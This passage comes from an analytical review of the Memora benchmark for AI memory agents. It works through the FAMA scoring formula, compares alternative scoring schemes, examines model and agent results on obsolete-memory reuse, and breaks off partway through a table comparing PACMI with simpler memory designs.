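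However, these judges had to discover what was missing, whereas Memora specifies what its judges should look for. Fox and colleagues' remedy was a step in that direction. They had the model list the facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one. With this procedure in a single prompt, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the correct notes. The best ordinary scoring design had flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions at about the same false-alarm rate. They estimated that having a list accounted for about a third of the improvement and that giving a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

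For both kinds of criterion in Memora, a judge checks whether a named fact is present, but the expected answers are opposite. An agent violates an absence criterion by including something, and the judges in these experiments detected included content well. If their weakness with omissions matters in Memora, it may matter more for presence criteria, where a judge has to notice that a required fact is missing.

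Studies disagree on whether judges are too lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assess feedback on students' programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote did not help, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that when human experts found a violation of an item in a scoring guide, three judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, and that these judges were stricter than the experts overall. The second study is probably the better guide to Memora because both use specific criteria, while the first study asked for a broad opinion on whether feedback was valid.

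A judge can still misapply a specific prohibition. Peng and colleagues give an example, condensed from a real case, in which a hidden instruction told an assistant to keep passwords and keys secret and not to mention the rule. The assistant refused to paste a key but cited the rule as its reason. When asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, the judge said yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though it had revealed the rule.

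The to-do criteria are easy to judge because the reply either mentions the library visit or doesn't. Recommendations are harder because an old preference can shape a suggestion without appearing in it. Suppose the agent tells the film fan to watch *Johnny Guitar*. The film fits the current preference because it stars Joan Crawford, but it also fits the old one because Nicholas Ray directed it. If the reply doesn't name Ray, a judge can mark the absence criterion correctly only if it can identify him as the director.

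## What does the combined score reward?

Memora turns an answer's memory presence accuracy (MPA) and forgetting absence accuracy (FAA) into one score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA). It starts from MPA and subtracts a penalty for obsolete memory:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − w(1 − FAA))

Here 1 − FAA is the share of absence criteria that the answer violates. The weight w, which Uddin and colleagues write as λ, is the fraction of the question's criteria that are absence criteria. If the penalty is larger than MPA, the score is 0 rather than negative.

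Uddin and colleagues calculate FAMA for each question and then average the results within each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. A question with three criteria therefore counts as much as one with thirty.

### From shares to items

The formula is easier to interpret when written with item counts instead of shares. The derivation and worked scores below follow from the Memora paper's definitions but do not appear in the paper.

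Suppose a question has P presence criteria and F absence criteria, and an answer gives p of the valid items and s of the obsolete ones. Then:

- MPA = p/P
- 1 − FAA = s/F
- w = F/(P + F)

Multiplying the last two gives the penalty. F cancels out, which leaves s/(P + F), so:

FAMA = max(0, p/P − s/(P + F))

Each valid item adds 1/P to the score, and each obsolete item subtracts 1/(P + F). The academic's to-do list has one open task and two finished ones, so P = 1 and F = 2. The open task is worth a full point and each finished task costs a third:

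| Reply | Calculation | FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| "You still need to prepare your lecture materials." | 1 − 0 | 1.00 |
| "Lecture materials and the library visit." | 1 − 1/3 | 0.67 |
| "Lecture materials, the library visit and the conference." | 1 − 2/3 | 0.33 |
| "Just the library visit." | 0 − 1/3, raised to 0 | 0.00 |
| "Your list is empty." | 0 − 0 | 0.00 |

If nothing relevant has become obsolete, as in Memora's question about step counts, there is no penalty and FAMA equals MPA.

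The formula gives no score for a question with only absence criteria, because there are no valid items to count and MPA is 0/0. This could happen if the user who outgrew Nicholas Ray's films asked for a recommendation without having mentioned any other taste in films. If an evaluator set MPA to 0 for such a question, every answer would score 0, even one that avoided all the obsolete memory.

### What an obsolete item costs

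Whenever a question has an absence criterion, P + F is larger than P, so an obsolete item lowers the score by less than a valid item raises it. Suppose a question has four valid items and one obsolete item to avoid. An answer with two valid items and nothing obsolete scores 2/4, or 0.50. An answer with three valid items and the obsolete one scores 3/4 − 1/5, or 0.55, so FAMA ranks it higher. That may suit a user who wants a reminder of everything they might have to do, but not one who will act on each item without checking it.

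The same imbalance affects what an agent should do when it is unsure. Suppose it finds a task in its store and estimates a probability q that the task is still open. Listing the task gains q/P on average and loses (1 − q)/(P + F). As long as the score is above zero, listing it pays when:

q > P/(2P + F)

The threshold is 1/4 for the to-do list and 4/9 for the question with four valid items and one obsolete item. It is below 1/2 for every question that has an absence criterion, so an agent designed to maximise FAMA should sometimes list a task that the user has probably finished. This could matter in practice because developers have started to tune systems to the score. *SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried nine settings for how readily its memory system stores a user's remarks, and used the one with the highest FAMA on Memora's weekly histories for its main comparisons.

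FAMA does not encourage hedging about a single value, such as the website deadline. Here P = 1 and F = 1, so the answer "March 15 and April 20" scores 0.50. An agent that picks the date it considers more likely will average at least 0.50, if its estimate is sound. Substring match and LongMemEval's judge both give full credit to an answer that includes both dates, so under those methods naming both could raise an agent's score but never lower it.

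The penalty for a mistake also depends on how much else has changed. "Lecture materials and the library visit" scores 0.67 when the user has finished two tasks. The same reply, with the same wrong reminder about the library visit, would score 0.50 if that visit were the only finished task and 0.90 if the user had finished nine tasks.

The weight is still useful because without it, the penalty would be s/F, and failing the only absence criterion in a question would deduct a whole point. An answer with all four valid items and the one obsolete item would then score 1 − 1 = 0, no better than giving no answer. With the weight, it scores 0.80.

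An agent that lists everything the user has ever mentioned scores P/(P + F). This strategy scores well when little has changed and badly when most of the stored information is obsolete, which seems reasonable.

### The floor at zero

"I don't know" and the outdated answer "March 15" both score 0 on the deadline question, even though a user who hears "I don't know" can look up the date and one who hears "March 15" may plan around it. Without the floor, "March 15" would score −0.50 and "I don't know" would still score 0.

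The floor can also affect answers that contain valid information. If a question has four valid items and eight obsolete ones, an answer with one valid item and three obsolete ones scores 1/4 − 3/12 = 0. Adding the other five obsolete items would make the answer much worse for the user, but the score would stay at 0.

Uddin and colleagues also report how far FAMA falls below MPA and treat a larger reduction as a sign of heavier reliance on obsolete memory. Because of the floor, the reduction for each question is the smaller of two quantities:

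MPA − FAMA = min(MPA, w(1 − FAA))

An agent that recalls little therefore has few points to lose. Suppose two agents both list the same obsolete tasks, the library visit and the conference, but only one also lists the lecture materials. That agent's score falls by two thirds of a point, while the other's does not fall. Reductions can be compared fairly only between systems with similar MPA, which makes the published results harder to interpret.

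The floor keeps each question's score between 0 and 1, so a very bad answer to one question cannot cancel out a good answer to another. Suppose an agent gets one deadline right and gives an outdated date for another. Its average is 0.50 with the floor and 0.25 without it. The 0.25 may be the better guide for someone deciding whether to trust the agent with deadlines, but the 0.50 is easier to read as the share of questions the agent answered correctly.

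### The same replies under other scores

The next table compares FAMA with four alternatives. Item F1 combines precision (the share of items in the answer that are valid) with recall, which equals MPA. It uses the word-overlap F1 formula but counts facts instead of words. The points column gives +1 for each valid item and −1 for each obsolete one, then divides the total by the number of valid items available. The last two rows are the answers to the question with four valid items and one obsolete item.

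| Reply | FAMA | Item F1 | Share of all criteria met | Every criterion met | Points, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture materials | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lecture materials, library | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All three tasks | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Library only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Empty list | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Two of four valid, none obsolete | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
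| Three of four valid, one obsolete | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |

The simplest alternative, reporting the share of all criteria that the answer meets, gives the empty list 0.67, the same score as a reply that lists the open task and one finished task.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of this. The paper adapts 137 Memora questions to a team of five agents. One agent leaves partway through the history, the other four process the sessions it misses, and it then returns and answers. The paper compares six ways of handling the returning agent's memory, including Reset, which starts the agent with an empty memory. With each of the three language models tested, Reset had the lowest MPA of the six but met the largest share of all criteria. It ranked fifth on FAMA every time.

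This is probably the best argument for the way FAMA combines the two shares. An obsolete item lowers both FAMA and the pooled score by 1/(P + F). But an answer needs valid information to score above zero on FAMA, while an empty answer gets F/(P + F) when the criteria are pooled.

Item F1 also scores an empty reply at zero, and it penalizes some errors that FAMA does not. The reply that added an invented passport renewal to the lecture materials would have an F1 of 0.67 but a FAMA of 1.00.

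However, precision penalises harmless extra facts just as much. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GroupAssistBench, a memory benchmark built from real group chats, and reports both recall and F1 for its factual questions. On questions that need a single memory, when both models received the full history, DeepSeek-v4-flash had higher recall than GPT-5.6-terra (0.77 to 0.69) but lower F1 (0.53 to 0.62), because the judge counted more additional facts in its answers. Those facts could be obsolete, invented or unnecessary, and F1 does not distinguish between them.

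F1 also fails to fix FAMA's preference for the contaminated answer in the last two rows. It widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.08.

### Requiring every criterion

An answer could instead pass only if it satisfies every criterion. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the medical benchmark PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls the more common practice of adding up points "compensatory", because strengths can offset faults, and sets a minimum threshold in its own scoring.

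This rule is attractive for a memory agent because a user who asks for a to-do list wants the current list, with no tasks missing and no finished tasks included. The rule also removes any benefit from trading an obsolete item for a valid one.

But it becomes very harsh as the number of criteria grows. Questions about Memora's quarterly histories have 16.3 criteria on average. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 43% of questions with that many. Judges' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If judges wrongly failed 2% of criteria, even a perfect agent would pass only about 72% of the time.

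The rule also can't distinguish between bad answers. Six of the seven replies in the table score 0, including the nearly correct list and the one with only the library visit. The rule would be most useful for short questions with serious consequences, or alongside a score that gives partial credit.

### Negative points

A scoring guide with negative points can rank giving an outdated answer below giving no answer. In the table, the points system gives the empty list 0 and the library visit −1. FAMA is also such a system, with a floor added. It is equivalent to giving +1 for each valid item and −P/(P + F) for each obsolete one, then dividing by P. Someone who thinks its penalties are too small could choose larger ones.

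HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is a prominent example. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is its net points divided by the sum of the positive points available.

The implementation of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, gives a worked example. A woman with type 2 diabetes asks about starting insulin and says she is scared of needles. A response can earn 22 points, including 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin and 6 for addressing her fear. It loses 8 points if it invents clinical information. A response that explained the reason for insulin, invented clinical information and met no other criteria would score (5 − 8)/22, or −0.14.

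Descriptions of HealthBench differ on what happens to that negative number. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative response score to 0. According to Inspect Evals, individual scores can stay negative, and only the final average has a floor. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure the same way. That account is more convincing because it also matches a working implementation.

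Where the floor is applied matters for the same reason as in FAMA. If the agent's only other response were perfect, its average would be 0.43 with the floor of zero applied after averaging, and 0.50 with it applied to each response first. HealthBench applies the floor after averaging, so harmful answers can reduce the credit from good ones.

Negative points also let a benchmark account for harm, whereas FAMA treats every obsolete item within a question alike. That is reasonable for most of Memora's content, such as film preferences and errands. It would be a poor way to score an assistant that recommended a restaurant using an outdated list of food allergies, because one error could be far more serious than several others combined.

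*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, deliberately makes some penalties large. It deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 points it awards for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. But it sets a minimum score for each answer, so a bad enough answer scores the same as an empty one.

GroupAssistBench subtracts points when a response uses obsolete memory. In one example, a group of friends plans to leave on a trip on May 1, then moves the departure to April 30. When a member asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs, the response can earn 3 points for including another member's wish for a window seat, and loses 2 for using the old date. Penalties range from 1 to 3 points, and the formula sets no minimum score for individual responses.

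It is difficult to decide how many points each penalty should carry. Hu, Zhang and colleagues based their penalty types on complaints from real users, but someone still had to set the points. *EvidenceAgentBench* used its author's draft scoring guides while physicians were still reviewing them. FAMA's weight comes directly from the number of criteria, so its designers did not have to judge whether using an old film preference is worse than using an old errand.

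Large penalties also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. When GroupAssistBench's judge disagreed with human annotators, it tended to apply penalties too often. Under FAMA, a false alarm on a question with 16 criteria lowers the score by only about 0.06.

### Two numbers instead of one

Another option is to report MPA and FAA without combining them. Consider four agents that answer many questions about deadlines that have moved once:

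| The agent's answers | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always both dates | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Half current date, half old date | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Half current date, half "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Half both dates, half "I don't know" | 50% | 50% | 25 |

The first three agents have the same FAMA, but most users would surely prefer the third, which never gives an outdated date. MPA and FAA show this difference, but they don't rank the agents, and they also lose information. The second and fourth agents have the same MPA and FAA, although only the second ever gives the current date without an outdated one. FAMA separates them because it combines the two shares within each answer before averaging. Reporting all three numbers takes little extra work, since anyone who calculates FAMA already has the other two.

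Xiong and colleagues report all three scores, and their results show that methods with similar FAMA can behave very differently. With the Qwen model, MemTX, a method that checks changes before committing them to memory, had the highest FAMA at 42.1, only about three points above Reset's 38.9. But MemTX satisfied 55.6% of presence criteria and 73.6% of absence criteria, while Reset satisfied 38.9% and 99.9%. MemTX therefore knew much more about the user, but it often repeated obsolete information, which Reset almost never did.

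The same thing can happen when a developer changes one part of a system. TRACE is a filter that selects which old memories a returning agent may still use. When Xiong and colleagues added it to a simple memory store, FAA rose from 67.8% to 74.2% and MPA fell from 55.0% to 52.0%. FAMA moved from 39.1 to 39.3, so a reader who saw only that score would think the filter had made almost no difference.

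## What did tests with paired criteria find?

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory agents on Memora. When the history covered a week, the agents scored much higher than the models. When it covered three months, their average scores were almost the same, because the agents recalled less of the valid memory and lost more points for obsolete memory.

### Long prompts and memory stores

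The four models were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None had a memory store, so each received the user's past sessions in its prompt along with the question. If the sessions did not all fit, Uddin and colleagues dropped the oldest. They ran every model in a standard mode and again with extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in text before answering.

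The agents were A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, MemoBase, MemoryOS and Nemori. Each took in the sessions one after another, saved information to its own store, and retrieved part of it for each question. A-Mem and LangMem search by comparing embeddings, and Nemori adds a keyword search. The other three ran as cloud services with proprietary search methods. All six used GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, to answer the questions.

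The table shows the average FAMA of each group. The maximum is 100 for each task and 300 for the sums in the last three rows. "Reasoning" in the first column is the task of combining several stored facts, not the extended reasoning mode.

| Task | Systems | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Models, standard | 24.8 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| | Models, extended reasoning | 24.3 | 22.4 | 19.1 |
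| | Agents | 57.3 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Recommending | Models, standard | 48.4 | 46.6 | 49.7 |
| | Models, extended reasoning | 49.8 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| | Agents | 53.5 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | Models, standard | 6.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| | Models, extended reasoning | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| | Agents | 17.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Sum of the three | Models, standard | 79.2 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| | Models, extended reasoning | 79.4 | 79.7 | 74.1 |
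| | Agents | 128.4 | 83.1 | 73.9 |

A memory store helped most with remembering. The agents still led on that task over three months, although every system scored lower on quarterly questions than on weekly ones. The models stayed near 50 on recommending, while the agents fell below 40. Uddin and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess a user's taste from the conversations still in its prompt, and that many different suggestions are acceptable.

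Scores on the reasoning task were very low. If the 150 weekly questions divide evenly among the three tasks, A-Mem's weekly score of 2 is equivalent to one fully correct answer out of 50. Extended reasoning changed scores little on average. Its largest effect was to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's monthly recommendation score from 39.0 to 60.9.

The agents also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. A-Mem had the highest score for weekly remembering (71.8) and the lowest for weekly recommending (35.0). MemoBase showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 43.6 for remembering and 68.9 for recommending.

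Truncation is unlikely to explain the models' low weekly scores. The full-length sample sessions in the paper are mostly about 350 words long, so a week's history would be roughly 70,000 tokens and a quarter's close to a million. A week should therefore have fit in the prompts of at least three of the four models. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 25.3 on weekly remembering, far below A-Mem's score with a much weaker answering model. Perhaps the models could not pick out a few relevant remarks among 155 sessions, but nobody has published an analysis of their errors.

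### The penalty for obsolete memory

The reduction for obsolete memory is a system's presence accuracy (MPA) minus its FAMA. Between the weekly and quarterly histories, the average reduction fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points for models in standard mode and rose from 18.2 to 29.5 for agents. These figures and the presence accuracy in the next table are sums over the three tasks.

| Systems | Weekly MPA | Reduction | Share lost | Quarterly MPA | Reduction | Share lost |
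|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, standard | 111.8 | 32.6 | 29% | 92.0 | 17.8 | 19% |
| Models, extended reasoning | 109.4 | 30.2 | 28% | 87.6 | 13.6 | 15% |
| Agents | 146.6 | 18.2 | 12% | 103.1 | 29.5 | 29% |

On presence accuracy alone, the agents still scored higher than the models over three months, 103.1 to 92.0, but the penalty for obsolete memory removed that lead. Checking only for the right information would have suggested that a memory store helps with long histories, while the FAMA scores show no average benefit in this experiment.

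Uddin and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to truncation, not to the models becoming better at forgetting, since a model cannot repeat an old preference from a session that is no longer in its prompt. An obsolete statement is always older than the one that replaced it, so dropping the oldest sessions tends to remove the old value first. The model may then appear to have handled the change correctly.

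FAMA's design could produce part of the same pattern. No answer can score below zero, so a system that recalls less has fewer points to lose. Between the weekly and quarterly histories, the models' presence accuracy fell by 18%, but their reduction fell by 45%. If they had kept losing 29% of their presence accuracy, the quarterly reduction would have been about 27 points instead of 17.8, so lower recall alone probably does not explain the fall. The averages are not enough to confirm this, because the minimum of zero applies to each question separately, and a model that recalls everything for some questions and nothing for others will reach it more often.

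The results for individual models fit the truncation explanation reasonably well. Qwen3-32B, which has the shortest context window of the four, lost 21% of its presence accuracy on weekly histories and only 7% on quarterly ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which has a much longer one, lost 37% on weekly histories and 27% on quarterly ones.

Neither truncation nor the floor can explain the agents' result. Their presence accuracy fell by 30%, which should have left them fewer points to lose, but their reduction rose by about 60%. The quarterly questions also have about three times as many criteria as the weekly ones, so each obsolete item usually lowers the score by less. The agents must therefore have violated more absence criteria.

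The clearest evidence comes from A-Mem, whose presence accuracy was almost identical on weekly and quarterly histories (118.0 and 118.6) while its reduction rose from 9.1 to 37.9. All six agents had a larger reduction after three months than after one week, but A-Mem and LangMem account for nearly three quarters of the total increase. Mem0's reduction rose only from 10.4 to 12.3, partly because it recalled so little over the longer period.

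### A different ranking after a month

The penalty also changed the order of the agents. Here are their monthly results, again summed over the three tasks:

| Agent | MPA | Reduction | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 132.2 | 31.1 | 101.1 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| MemoBase | 107.2 | 21.6 | 85.6 |
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 28.4 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 29.5 | 82.5 |
| Mem0 | 78.6 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

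Nemori rises from fifth place on presence accuracy to second on FAMA, passing MemoryOS, A-Mem and MemoBase. A developer comparing only presence accuracy would choose MemoryOS over Nemori, even though MemoryOS loses almost twice as many points for obsolete memory.

The new ranking is fragile, though. Nemori's final score is only 5.6 points out of 300 above MemoryOS's, and the lead comes entirely from remembering. MemoryOS scored higher on the other two tasks, and Nemori scored zero on reasoning. Uddin and colleagues' error bars show variation between tasks or history lengths, not between repeated runs, so it is unclear whether repeating the test would produce the same ranking. The difference in the reductions is larger and more convincing than the difference in the final scores.

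### What went wrong in 75 answers

Uddin and colleagues also read 75 incorrect answers, 25 from the best-performing agent on each task.

| Task | Outdated memory not forgotten | Incomplete retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | 16 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Remembering | not reported | 18 of 25 |
| Reasoning | not reported | 25 of 25 |

In one recommendation error, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. FAMA was designed to penalise this kind of reliance on outdated information.

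The remembering errors were mostly omissions. For example, one user asked the agent to keep a project's objectives and deadlines, and later added the collaborators and a risk assessment. The agent's summary contained nothing false, but it left out both additions.

On the reasoning task, a typical agent had heard about several expenses and a monthly budget, and replied that the user was within budget without working out how much was left. Uddin and colleagues classify this as incomplete retrieval. But an agent could give the same vague reply after retrieving every expense, if the answering model did not do the subtraction or did not think the user wanted a figure. The classification is more plausible for missing parts of a document than for a missing calculation. (Other experiments test storage, retrieval and answering separately.)

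The sample is also small. Outdated memory accounted for 16 of the 25 errors on the recommending task, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. Because each task's errors come from the agent that did best on that task, some of the differences between tasks may be differences between agents.

Even so, the errors suggest that failing to retrieve valid memory is a larger problem than failing to forget. Incomplete retrieval accounts for 50 of the 75 errors, and the scores show a similar pattern. On quarterly histories, the average agent missed 197 of the 300 available points by leaving out valid memory, then lost 29 more for including obsolete memory. FAMA deducts less for an obsolete item than for a missing valid one, so this comparison understates the problem of obsolete reuse. But if the average agent had never repeated anything obsolete, with no other change, it would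 still have scored only about a third of the maximum.

### Two differences at once

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a memory store, because the agents differed from the models in more than their use of memory. The models answered directly from the history, while the agents retrieved selected memories and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, which is much less capable than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

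This probably makes the agents' lead on remembering more impressive, since a weaker model wrote their answers. The models' lead on recommending, however, could come from knowing more films and books or from following instructions better, and have little to do with memory. A fairer test would give GPT-5.2 the memories that an agent retrieved, and give GPT-4o-mini as much of the raw history as it can read. Uddin and colleagues did not test either combination.

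Scores are easier to compare between agents, which all use the same answering model, than between weekly and quarterly histories. Quarterly histories are longer and contain more changes, but their questions also have more criteria, so an agent could score lower on them simply because each answer requires more items.

Memora's simulated users mostly announce their changes, as with the library visit and Nicholas Ray's films. The assistant in the conversation often confirms the change. For example, after the user says they now prefer Joan Crawford to James Stewart, it replies that it will update their preferences. An agent that reads the whole session then sees the same change clearly stated twice. This makes the agents' poor results more striking, but it also means Memora mainly tests changes that are easy to recognise.

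### Later scores

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reran three of the same agents on Memora's weekly histories as baselines for their system, SLICE-Mem. They used Qwen3-30B as the answering model and one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, instead of three. The table compares the averages over the three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Uddin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50.0 | 24.1 |
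| Mem0 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| A-Mem | 36.3 | 35.7 |

LangMem fell from first place in the original experiment (50.0) to last among the systems that Chen and colleagues tested (24.1). It uses a language model to write its memories, and the new experiment changed that model too. A stronger model would not necessarily raise the score, since LangMem did better when the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the memories (29.8) than when Qwen3-30B did. A-Mem, by contrast, had almost the same average in both experiments and a similar profile, with strong remembering and weak reasoning. A FAMA score therefore applies to the whole configuration, including the model that writes the memories, and not to the memory system alone.

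Chen and colleagues' best baseline was MemOS, with 46.7. SLICE-Mem scored 46.6 without using a generative model to build its memory. In their earlier evaluation with the same settings, SLICE-Mem scored 48.5, so differences of about two points may mean little. SLICE-Mem also had an advantage over the other systems because the classifier that decides which remarks to keep was trained partly on 500 labelled remarks from Memora's quarterly histories. This training exposed it to the way Memora's simulated users mention facts.

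These tests support the finding that agents reuse obsolete memory most often when making recommendations. On the recommendation task, Mem0, MemOS, LightMem and SLICE-Mem satisfied between 76% and 83% of the presence criteria but only 35% to 43% of the absence criteria. Their answers usually reflected the user's current taste but often included an old one too. A-Mem and LangMem satisfied over 60% of the absence criteria but only about half of the presence criteria.

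Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this with an extra step in which a language model marks outdated entries so that ordinary searches skip them. This step did not help with recommendations. The share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 35% to 29% when the larger Qwen model did the marking, and to about 34% with the smaller one. One possible reason is that the model is instructed to leave entries alone when a conflict is uncertain or partial, and changes in taste are often both. For example, someone who now prefers Joan Crawford may still enjoy a James Stewart film.

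Xiong and colleagues tested newer answering models on their adapted questions about a returning agent. With the MemTX method, FAMA was 42.1 for Qwen3.5-122B, 44.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 44.7 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Changing the memory method affected FAMA more than changing the model did. With Qwen3.5-122B, scores for the six methods ranged from 34.2 to 42.1. These scores are not comparable with the original ones because Xiong and colleagues selected questions that involve a change and used a different judge.

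Genies calls the Memora results "humbling" and mentions follow-up spot checks on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The paper's full results, however, cover models from 2025 and agents that answered with a model from 2024. They are good evidence of how memory stores behaved as histories grew, but a weak basis for estimating how well the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

### Would real users be harder?

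Uddin and colleagues describe Memora as a lower bound on the difficulty of long-term memory. They argue that real conversations add implicit changes and contradictory signals, so a system that fails on Memora is unlikely to cope with real users.

This is convincing for a single change. A statement like "I've grown out of his style" is easier to act on than a gradual loss of interest that the user never mentions. A good Memora score would also be weak evidence that an agent can handle unstated changes. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TRACE, scored one to two points below MemTX on Memora with all three models, but on a part of the STALE benchmark in which nobody states the change outright, its accuracy with the Qwen model was 52%, compared with 30% for MemTX.

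But Memora is harder than ordinary use in other ways. Its quarterly histories contain about 13 memory operations a day, and most people probably don't tell an assistant about their tastes and plans that often. Some presence criteria also require details the user did not ask for, such as an average step count.

An assistant with a quarterly score of about 25 out of 100 might therefore still answer most everyday requests well, because nothing relevant had changed. Testing the lower-bound claim, that assistants would do at least as badly on everyday requests, would require the same systems to answer questions about real users' histories. Uddin and colleagues say they did not attempt this because they would have needed users' consent, careful privacy protection, and people to annotate weeks or months of changing facts by hand.

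## When does an old fact belong in an answer?

An absence criterion suits a request for a current to-do list, but for some questions a good answer has to include the obsolete fact. If the website deadline has moved from March 15 to April 20, the right way to treat the March date depends on what the user asks:

| Question | What a good answer does with March 15 |
|---|---|
| "When is the redesign due?" | Leaves it out, or says that the date has changed |
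| "What should I finish before the March 15 launch?" | Corrects it |
| "What was the original deadline?" | Gives it as the answer |
| "How has the deadline changed?" | Gives it as the first of two dates |

A check that only looks for the March date would penalize good answers to the last three questions and some good answers to the first.

### Four ways to match an absence criterion

When a judge finds an old fact in an answer, there are at least four possible explanations:

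- The agent used the fact as current, for example by planning the work around March 15. This is obsolete reuse, which the criterion should catch.
- The agent mentioned it as a contrast, as in "April 20, moved from March 15".
- The user asked about the past.
- The match is a coincidence. The agent gave the April deadline and also reminded the user of a dentist's appointment on March 15.

Memora's wording does not always separate mentioning a completed task from listing it as still to do. One to-do criterion is "Does the response mention the task: Visit university library?" An agent might reply, "You still need to prepare your lecture materials. You've already been to the library." Both sentences are true, but the second mentions the library visit, so a judge that follows the wording will fail the reply on one of its two absence criteria, which lowers its FAMA to 0.67. An agent that wrongly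 lists the library visit as still to do gets the same score.

The film criterion, "Does the response reflect or mention the user's preference for James Stewart?", is more ambiguous. The expected answer is no, but the sample reply from Uddin and colleagues says the user has been "leaning away from James Stewart". A judge might decide that this mentions the preference, because it implies the user once liked Stewart, or that it reflects the opposite preference. The judges' instructions to accept indirect references favour the first reading.

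A good recommendation with a sensible explanation scores 0.67 if the judge fails the reply, while the same recommendation without the explanation scores 1.00. It is unclear how often this happens in Memora, because FAA counts contrast and reuse together.

The opposite error is also possible, because an answer can rely on an old fact without stating it. The recommendation of *Johnny Guitar*, for example, never names Nicholas Ray. Similarly, "Aim to finish testing by March 8, a week before launch" relies entirely on the old launch date, March 15, but doesn't contain it.

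A judge may be unable to tell from a film's cast why the agent chose it. *Vertigo* stars Stewart, but an agent with no memory of the user might suggest it because it is a famous classic. *The Ice Follies of 1939* stars both Crawford and Stewart, so an agent could choose it based only on the user's current taste.

### Judging use separately from correctness

*PACMI* deals with much of this by changing what the judge has to decide. Its judge gives three separate verdicts on each answer:

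- whether the answer is correct, meaning that it does what the benchmark's designers specified for that question
- whether it reuses obsolete memory
- whether it corrects an outdated premise, if the question contains one

The instructions for the second verdict count an answer as reusing obsolete memory if it relies on the old fact as though it were current, but not if it rejects the fact or mentions it only as a contrast. For a question about the past, the old fact counts as reuse only if the answer presents it as current. The prompt also requires that the old fact "support the answer", so merely appearing there is not enough.

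This judge also receives much more information than Memora's: the question, the expected behaviour, the memories the agent retrieved, a list of the obsolete ones and the new evidence that replaced them. It can therefore compare the March 8 advice with the obsolete deadline. A judge given only the advice would have no sign that it might be wrong.

The benchmark has 100 cases across five subject areas, including personal profiles, work projects and finance. Each case has six existing memories and one new piece of evidence that makes one of them obsolete. Three questions follow: one about the current state, one that assumes the old fact is still true, and one about the past.

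PACMI is also the name of the memory system the paper tests. It keeps every memory and gives each one a state. Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The new address supersedes the old one and casts doubt on memories that depend on it, such as an assumption about the user's commute. The system finds these dependent memories by following the links between memories, a process the paper calls cascading invalidation.

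When a question arrives, the system ranks memories mainly by similarity and adjusts each score according to the memory's state:

| State | Meaning | Current question | Historical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Still supports current answers | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 | +0.12 |
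| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 | +0.12 |

The same entry can therefore rank low for "Where do I live?" and high for "Where did I live before?" A separate step, the premise checker, tests whether a question assumes a superseded fact is still true. If so, it adds the old and current facts to the prompt and tells the answering model to correct the mistake.

The next table compares PACMI with five simpler designs. The first three columns of results show correct answers out of 100, and the last shows how many of all 300 answers reused obsolete memory.

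| Method | Current | False premise | Historical | Obsolete reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 30 |
| Similarity and recency | 100 | 39 | 95 | 12 |
| Rewriting memories in place | 100 | 47 | 42 | 8 |
| Superseding directly replaced facts | 97 | 43 | 100 | 10 |
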